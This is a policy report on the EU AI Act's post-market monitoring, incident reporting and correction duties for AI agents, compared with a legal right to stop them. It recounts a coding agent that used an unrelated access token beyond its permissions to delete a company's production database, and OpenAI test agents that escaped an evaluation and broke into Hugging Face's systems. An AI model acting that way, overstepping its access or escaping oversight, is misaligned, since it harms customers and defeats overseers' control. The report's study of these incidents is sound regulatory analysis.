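# Post-market monitoring and correction duties for AI agents, compared with the right to stop them

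## What separates monitoring and correction duties from a right to stop?

Post-market monitoring and correction duties are legal obligations a company has after it releases a product. The company must keep collecting data on how the product performs, report serious failures to a public authority, and repair the product or take it off the market if it proves unsafe. Makers of medicines, medical devices and cars have had such duties for decades. The European Union's 2024 AI Act extends them to AI systems.

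A right to stop is a legal power, or a design feature required by law, that lets a person halt a system while it is running. Its value is most in doubt for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as web browsers, payment services and databases, with little human supervision. An agent can finish an action before anyone notices that it began. If a stop button gives little control over such a system, duties to monitor and correct it may have to provide more of that control.

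### From action to repair

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental firms, describes an April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's systems when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It looked for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send one command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups, and all this took nine seconds.

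Crane detected the deletion quickly and alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes. Much of the harm came later, on the Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect their rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The command had run to completion, so there was nothing left to stop. Repair began with a three-month-old backup and a day spent rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

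Besides recovering the customer's data, Railway changed its programming interface to match its web dashboard, which already held every deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it. Before the change, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a deletion command sent directly to the interface took effect at once. The delay now protects all customers, whether the command comes from an agent, a script or an engineer.

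A right to stop works near the beginning of this line from action to repair. A person can refuse to approve the command or halt the agent before the command completes. PocketOS had no approval step, so someone would have had to notice the problem, understand it and act within nine seconds. Monitoring, reporting and correction start at detection. Logs and complaints reveal the failure, a report alerts an authority, and the provider then changes the system or removes it. This comes too late for the first victim, but in time to protect people who would have suffered the same failure later.

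The number of people in each group depends on the correction delay, the time from the first failure until someone has changed the system or switched it off everywhere it runs. Railway needed a few days to fix its interface. The agent's correction delay has no publicly known end. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. If the same agent were connected to another host whose interface still deletes at once, it could presumably cause another such deletion.

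### One run or every copy

A provider's agent usually runs in many copies at once, for many customers, on the same model and software, so a defect in one copy is likely to be in all of them. Live intervention, in which a person approves, overrides or halts an action while it is under way, affects only one run, and the other copies keep running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, uses a medical example to distinguish real-time from systemic oversight. A radiologist exercises real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report for a particular patient, while a system designer exercises systemic oversight by watching for declining performance over many tasks and eventually retraining the model.

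Suppose an agent fails badly in one run out of 100,000, and customers start a million runs a day. About ten runs will fail badly each day, spread across perhaps hundreds of businesses. A supervisor at any one business might wait months to see a failure and would take it for a fluke. A provider that collects reports from all of them could see a pattern within a week. But an attentive supervisor may still save a run that goes wrong in front of them, which the provider can't do by analyzing reports.

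A halt can reach every copy, as a correction can, so the two do not always differ in target. Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. To bring them back, it had to correct the weakness that the government had cited. It trained a filter against that weakness and finished restoring the models on 1 July.

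Stopping agents takes less knowledge than correcting them, at either scale. In July 2026 some 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, Perez reports, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face only had to see that something was going wrong, but to correct the agents, someone had to find out whose they were and why they had attacked, and be able to change them.

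### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility by role. *Article 3* (European Commission online edition) defines the provider as the company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system. If the Act had governed the PocketOS case, Cursor would have been the provider of the agent, Anthropic the provider of the model inside it, and PocketOS the deployer. Railway would probably have had no role, even though it made the only correction that anyone has announced. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the companies behind the tools that agents use are often providers of neither a system nor a model, which leaves them largely outside the Act.

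The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Under the Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which listed EU laws already require an outside assessment, as they do for many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

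The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission confirms in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the high-risk duties apply to an agent only if its use makes it high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do: one that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent mainly raises questions of transparency and product security. An agent like the one at PocketOS would therefore normally fall outside both the stop requirement and the monitoring duties for high-risk systems, however much damage it did.

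The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already in use, does most of the enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues list unannounced inspections, fines and orders to take corrective action among its powers. Such an order can go as far as withdrawal, which ends further supply of a system, or recall, which takes back or disables systems that deployers already have. Like a right to stop, a recall can switch a system off, but it does so through an investigation and a decision about the product.

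*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, contains the stop requirement. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under paragraph 4(e), they must also be able to intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", after which it must halt in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", given the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

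This is narrower than the phrase "right to stop" may suggest, because the capability belongs to the overseers and not to, for example, a customer stranded at a rental counter. Perez adds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may start again. Perez argues more broadly that a stop is an institution, which needs settled answers to such questions as well as a working switch.

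EU law requires a provider to build in the means of interrupting a system and, under Articles 72 and 73, to monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Doing one of these well does not excuse the provider from the other. Calling correction an "alternative" to stopping is therefore a proposal about where regulators and providers should put their effort, and which safeguard the public should rely on when overseers can't keep up with an agent. There is still time to debate that proposal before the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

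### The case for relying on correction

People cannot keep pace with fast agents, and reviewing faster would not solve the problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes agents as producing streams of tiny actions with no identifiable point where a person should step in. Each action may be low-stakes even when together they do severe damage. Having a person review every action would defeat the autonomy that the deployer wanted from an agent.

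Gardhouse and colleagues find a further weakness in emergency switches, because someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger a shutdown, and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. They also argue that Article 14 naively assumes overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time. If the law requires a stop button, a provider may well install one and assign an employee who approves whatever appears on the screen. The provider can document both without making the agent any safer.

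So the law should require results over time, which is usually called continuous compliance. A system must meet the legal requirements throughout its life, not only on the day of its release. The provider can choose how to achieve this. It might narrow the agent's permissions, set automatic limits or build in a delay like Railway's. The provider can often change every copy at once, and it can gather evidence of failures too rare for any single deployer to recognise. Testing before release cannot supply all of that evidence, because agents are meant to work flexibly and without step-by-step instructions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the sequences of actions and failures that such a system makes possible.

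*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes a stronger case against the stop button than for correction. It points towards a third mode of oversight, separate from live monitoring and periodic audit, in which developers build guardrails before deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have a continuing view of how agents behave in practice, but they doubt rollbacks as much as stop switches, because there is no safe state to return to once an agent has done something irreversible.

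### The case for keeping the power to interrupt

A later correction does not help a person whose harm cannot be undone. Mitchell and colleagues, who also supply much of the case against human overseers, begin their argument with this problem. Agents can delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. Reviewing the output afterwards does not reliably catch such errors, and testing beforehand cannot anticipate them all, so somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it is running. They accept that people currently do this badly and that long use of automation makes them worse at it. They conclude that developers and deployers should redesign the overseer's job, with deliberate points of friction, better displays and staff rotation.

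Correction also comes only after people have been harmed, because the provider learns from past failures. That may be tolerable when each failure is small and fixing it protects thousands of later users, but it is a bad tradeoff when the first failure is a disaster. Perez sees existing courts and agencies as weakest against small harms that someone must interrupt before they add up, and catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for an authority to build a record.

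Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar view by studying financial, data protection and online platform regulation. They argue that retrospective supervision no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts autonomously. Supervisors have always assumed that a regulated firm knows and can control the risks of what it does. With agents, the model's developer knows its limitations, the firm using it knows the task, and nobody has a complete picture. Correction may take a long time if these parties must first share what they know. Reed and colleagues want regulation to be active rather than reactive, which involves more than adding a stop button.

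Perez's figures suggest that people seldom interrupt harmful AI systems today. Perez had two language models code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Cases enter the database because something went wrong, so a stop early enough to prevent all harm would seldom appear in it. The figure therefore shows that stopping is often absent when harm occurs, but it provides little evidence of how well stopping works when someone is ready to do it.

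An irreversible harm may also happen too fast for a person to interrupt. The deletion at PocketOS looked permanent and took nine seconds. Railway's correction made a stop possible by delaying deletions for 48 hours, during which a customer can cancel. Not every action allows such a delay. A payment might wait two days at some cost to the business, but an agent steering a vehicle cannot wait, and once an agent has published a customer's medical file, there is nothing left to cancel.

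## What does the EU AI Act require once a high-risk system is in use?

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in use start with logging, followed by monitoring by the provider and the deployer, and then suspension, correction and reports to an authority. This order matches how failures are repaired, since a provider can repair a failure only after it has been recorded and someone has noticed it.

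### Logs and monitoring

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial change, and they must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match. It has no such list for other systems, so a recruitment agent's log could hold every page the agent opened and every tool it used, or little more than a name, a score and a time.

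Article 19 requires the provider to keep those of these logs that are under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, most of its logs are stored there. Companies whose tools the agent uses, such as an email service or a job board, also hold records of what it did, but the Act usually does not require them to keep those records. Six months may be too short for the people affected. A job applicant who first hears of a pattern of discrimination seven months after being rejected may find that nobody still has the record.

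*Article 72*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, also requires the provider to set up a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects, documents and analyses data on how the high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The provider therefore cannot just wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

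Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. It leaves the provider to decide how often to check, how large a sample to take, and how much worse the results must get before it acts. The provider sets this out in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the Article gives the provider no power to demand it. A provider whose customers run the agent on their own servers would have to secure access by contract.

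The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The change will also make plans harder to compare, and a provider could write a thin plan without departing from any prescribed form.

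### Suspension and correction

Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

So the post-market duties include a requirement to stop. A deployer that has reason to suspect a risk must suspend all its use of the system, even if it does not know the cause. This is broader than the stop button in Article 14, which may halt only one run. But suspension protects only the people affected by that deployer's system.

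Article 20 sets out the provider's main duty to act. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately take the corrective action needed to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawal alone would leave existing customers' copies running, so it would rarely be enough for an agent that is already doing harm. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately, with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authority.

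Article 20 applies when a high-risk system does not conform to the Act, but a system can harm people and still conform. The Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. If a recruitment agent's instructions give an error rate of one applicant in fifty, and the agent wrongly rejects applicants at that rate, it may still conform, and the provider may owe those people no correction. If the rate doubles, or if the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group, the provider has reason to doubt that the system conforms and must act.

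### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Some failures also require a report to the authorities. Article 3(49) treats an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
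- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on the system's output, such as a doctor who delays treatment because of a wrong analysis. The definition excludes near misses, since the incident must lead to one of these results. Point (c) is the only one without the word "serious", so its wording could cover unlawful discrimination against a single job applicant. It might not cover an agent that rejected hundreds of good applicants at random, because EU law gives nobody a fundamental right to an accurate assessment of their CV.

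*Article 73*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets the time limits. The provider must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a person has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure under point (b) and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may file an incomplete report first.

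The deadlines in Article 73 are for reporting the incident to an authority. Article 20 separately requires the provider to correct the fault immediately. A provider that learns of a discriminatory fault, leaves the agent running for two weeks and files its report on the fifteenth day may have met the Article 73 deadline, but it has broken Article 20. A provider that repairs the fault within an hour must still report the incident. Neither Article fixes a date by which the provider must have repaired or disabled every copy, so neither sets a numerical limit on the correction delay.

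Reporting can also delay a repair. Article 73 obliges the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. To act quickly, it can file an incomplete report at once and preserve a copy of the faulty version. Preserving a conventional program is fairly easy, but a copy of an agent would have to include the exact model, its instructions, its tools and whatever it had stored in memory at the time, and another company may host the model.

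Who receives the report depends on who built the agent. Since the 2026 amendments, a provider that developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it usually reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which passes the information to a national authority. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only infringements of fundamental rights, under point (c), and injuries are reported through the existing system for devices.

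Official guidance could clear up some of the doubts about what counts as a serious incident. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form that September and took comments until 7 November, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the first aim of reporting as an early warning system, which would let authorities spot harmful patterns as they develop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after the amendments appeared in late July 2026, describes the final guidance as still unpublished, and none seems to have followed since.

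### Which duties apply now

The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties, but not those in Articles 72 and 73. The amending regulation defers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except for one provision on guidelines, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This delays Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26, which are all in those sections. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the deferral does not mention, so they have formally applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that date as unchanged.

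The monitoring and reporting duties probably bind hardly anyone yet. Both apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets the criteria for high-risk status, has been deferred. Article 72 also requires providers to evaluate compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. In addition, Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless a system's design changes significantly after them. All high-risk systems now in use reached the market before those dates. The amending regulation does not explicitly say that the duties are not yet binding, and a cautious provider might report a grave incident anyway, but an authority would find it hard to punish a provider today for failing to monitor or report.

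AI in regulated products may end up with different duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and may limit the Act's requirements there, including the duties to keep logs and take corrective action. Machinery has moved further out of the Act. The Commission must write equivalents of several AI Act provisions, including Articles 72 and 73, into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

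### A recruitment agent that wrongly rejects applicants

Suppose a software company launches a recruitment agent in January 2028, when the rules for Annex III uses apply. Hiring is a high-risk use, so all the duties above cover the agent. The agent reads CVs, looks up applicants' professional profiles and sends rejections. Employers in several EU countries use it, including a retail chain in Ireland, where a personnel manager reviews the results once a month.

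On Monday 6 March, the provider releases an update that lowers the score of anyone with a long gap in employment. The agent begins to reject qualified women who have returned to work after maternity leave. The example uses invented dates for when people notice the problem and when the authority reaches its finding, but the time limits come from the Act.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who must act |
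|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The agent rejects the first of these applicants and records the rejection in its log. | Whoever controls the log must keep it for at least six months, so until 6 September. |
| 3 April | The manager sees that almost nobody with a career break has reached an interview, and suspects discrimination. | The retailer must suspend the agent and immediately inform the provider, then the Irish authority. |
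| 3 April | The provider reads the retailer's message and finds the same pattern among other employers. | The provider must immediately correct or disable the agent for all customers and investigate the cause. |
| 5 April | Two days have passed since the provider learned of the incident. | The provider must have reported it, if it is a widespread infringement. |
| 18 April | Fifteen days have passed. | The provider must have reported it in any other case. |
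| 25 April | Seven days have passed since a report filed on the last permitted day. | The authority must have taken appropriate measures. |
| 15 May | The authority concludes that the agent still does not comply. | The authority must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. |
| Early June | The longest period the authority may allow, 15 working days, runs out. | The provider must have completed the recall by disabling the agent for every employer. |

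The incident is reportable under point (c) because EU law forbids sex discrimination in hiring. The two-day limit probably applies, since it covers widespread infringements, which include the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at the same time. A provider that updates all its customers together can commit such an infringement overnight, so the shortest deadline may be the usual one for agents sold across Europe.

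Nobody noticed the failure for four weeks, and no deadline covers that period. Closer monitoring by the retailer under Article 26 or the provider under Article 72 could have shortened it. The retailer reviewed only its own applicants, once a month. The provider could have compared rejection rates across all employers in the days before and after its update. Whether it had to do so depends on what active and systematic monitoring means for this kind of product, which the Commission's guidance may or may not settle.

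A provider that obeys Article 20 never reaches the last rows of the table. It restores the earlier version on 3 or 4 April, after a correction delay of about four weeks. If the provider disputes the finding or tries a repair that fails, the delay grows to about three months. It could be longer, because the Act sets no deadline for the authority's conclusion, which comes on 15 May in this example. In the meantime, the retailer's suspension protects only people who apply to the retailer, so applicants to other employers depend on the provider.

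None of these steps gives the rejected women another chance at the job. Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system, but it does not require the employer to reopen decisions the system has already made. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86, but would have to rely on discrimination law for a remedy.

### When a changed agent becomes a different system

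Restoring the earlier version solves the problem only if the provider knows which version met the requirements and can still run it, and for an agent, both can be uncertain.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. For recruitment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body, and declares that the system meets the requirements. The system as assessed is the baseline for judging later changes.

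Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn while in use if the provider determined those changes and their effect on performance at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

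In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies this test to a recruitment tool. A retailer buys a system that its provider assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the assessment did not cover the new purpose or the new data.

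Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the unchanged tool for every job it advertises. It might retrain the model on the past twelve months of applications, which could shift results between demographic groups. It might use the provider's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Or the provider might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. According to Schnurr, how such changes are judged depends heavily on what the initial assessment anticipated.

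Schnurr observes that providers therefore have a strategic choice in how broadly to write that assessment. A narrow assessment makes many later changes substantial, while a broad one lets the provider update freely. If it is broad enough, comparing the updated system with the assessed one means little. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from a lenient test. But the difficulty it describes follows from the Act's own definition, regardless of who supported the work.

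An agent can change in more ways than the tool in these examples. Giving an agent a new tool changes what it can do, even if the model stays the same. If the recruitment agent gains access to applicants' social media accounts, it can reject people for reasons it could not have discovered before. Companies the Act does not cover can also change an agent's effects. When Railway introduced its 48-hour delay, the agent's deletion command became reversible, although nobody had changed the agent.

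The problem is hardest when the agent has memory. Suppose it keeps notes on which applicants each employer eventually hires, and gives higher scores to new applicants who resemble them. After a year, each employer's copy of the product behaves differently. Nobody released an update, so nobody had an obvious occasion to ask whether the system was still the one the provider had assessed. The exemption for learning systems might cover this if the provider described the memory beforehand, but describing how the memory works is much easier than predicting how each copy will perform after a year of use.

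A provider could log, with each action, the model version, instructions, tools and memory the agent was using. Investigators could then at least reconstruct which system made a given decision. Article 12 requires logs to help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, but it does not list these items.

A change to one AI system can also affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a ward system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. The update probably does not count as a substantial modification of either system, yet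 the combination has become more dangerous. The duty in Article 72 to analyse interactions with other AI systems fits this case, provided that the ward system's provider learns of the update.

Some agents have no assessed baseline. Schnurr gives the example of a general-purpose office assistant whose provider adds planning and tool use. Once a company connects it to internal systems, the assistant may start doing work that contributes to hiring decisions, even though nobody deployed it for that. Under the Act, a company that changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr argues that this rule works poorly when the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour rather than from anyone's choice. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover connected and agentic systems that coordinate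 linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. The guidelines leave open which company would then owe the duties, at least in the part that Arthur Cox summarises.

Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The retailer that added video analysis would take over monitoring, incident reports and correction for its version, and the original company would cease to be the provider of that version. This can move the duty to correct away from the company best able to carry it out, because the retailer cannot retrain a model it does not control. The 2026 amendments reduce this problem by specifying the help that the original provider owes. It must provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It need not help if it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its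 system into a high-risk one.

If the provider of the recruitment agent retrains the model to remove the bias, and the initial assessment did not foresee such retraining, the repaired agent may need a new conformity assessment because the repair is itself a change. Going back to the earlier version avoids this possibility, so the provider has a legal as well as a practical reason to keep old versions available. That legal reason does not apply if the version first assessed already had the fault.

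The Act applies to older agents only if their design changes significantly, which its recitals treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date may keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. An agent that an employer first bought in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the Act for years. A provider that finds a deep flaw in such an agent has an incentive to leave the flaw in place, because redesigning the agent would subject it to every duty in the Act.

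## Do the duties reach general-purpose models and agents under test?

Most AI agents, such as those that write code, book travel or answer email, are not intended for any purpose on the Act's high-risk list, so the duties to monitor high-risk systems and report their failures do not apply to them. The nearest equivalent duties fall on the company that provides the general-purpose model inside the agent. Lawyers disagree about whether those duties begin before the company releases the model. The disagreement began to matter in practice in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

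### Agents with no listed purpose

Purpose is a workable test of whether a product with one job is high-risk. But a general agent does whatever its user asks, so its provider has some choice in how to describe its purpose. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by describing that purpose narrowly, or whether authorities may consider how people use the agent.

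Draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 would narrow the provider's choice. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised an office agent to personnel departments could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms of service.

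A provider can still keep its agent out of the category by consistently excluding the listed uses. The guidelines also do not change the list, which does not cover an agent just because it can delete a customer's database or attack a network.

### What model providers must report

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

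Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of such a model to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, whatever the agent's purpose. In the PocketOS case it would fall on Anthropic, which provided the model, not Cursor, which provided the agent. But Anthropic would have to learn of the incident before it could report it, and the deletion might not count as "serious harm to property" because the host later recovered the database.

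Article 55 gives no deadline in days. It also doesn't expressly require providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a model, as Article 20 does for high-risk systems. It does require them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which could mean changing the model, but this leaves them more room to decide what to do than Article 20 does.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Under the Code's Commitment 9, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out, a signatory must send its first report within:

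- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved, what evidence exists and how the signatory is responding. The signatory then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years, ten times the minimum for a high-risk system's logs.

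The Code also requires monitoring after release. Signatories must watch for four risks in particular: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must test models in realistic configurations, including as agents with tools. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict deployment or refrain from it. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that signatories must also take account of near misses, which the Act never mentions. The monitoring methods the Code suggests include watching software repositories and public forums for signs of how people and agents use the model.

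The provider must track much more than it must report. A near miss can oblige the provider to reassess its safety measures, but the AI Office may learn of the near miss only if a serious incident follows and the provider connects the two.

### Incident reports in California and New York

In the United States, comparable duties come from state law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define such incidents identically.

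| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
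| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

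New York has the shortest general deadline, but it applies to few events. New York and California both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million in the EU but $1 million in California. The EU fine would be for breaching Article 55, and missing a deadline in the voluntary Code would not be enough by itself.

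Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. He said the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

### Seven weeks from warning to attribution

The Hugging Face incident tests all these rules, because the harm was real, the victim was an outside company, and most of the agents ran on a model that nobody could buy. The main dates in 2026 come from Booth, from Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, and from Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*:

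- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent under test using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** An automated alert leads other OpenAI staff to related activity. They decide that the evaluation need not stop.
- **5 July:** An outage sets off a security response inside OpenAI.
- **11 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has detected an attack by AI agents. It has already gone to the police, without knowing whose agents they were.
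- **About 18 July:** OpenAI works out that the agents were its own.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces this publicly.

OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, but the date of that report does not appear to be public.

Accounts of when the attribution was made seem to conflict because they count from different events. Jackson and Ford put it about a week after the intrusion, which makes it about 18 July. Perez counts four days from detection, which would put Hugging Face's discovery around 14 July. Booth counts five days between the two public announcements.

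The agents moved quickly during the attack, but the people responsible for them had about six weeks' warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, they knew something was wrong and could have halted the evaluation, but they misjudged what they saw. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

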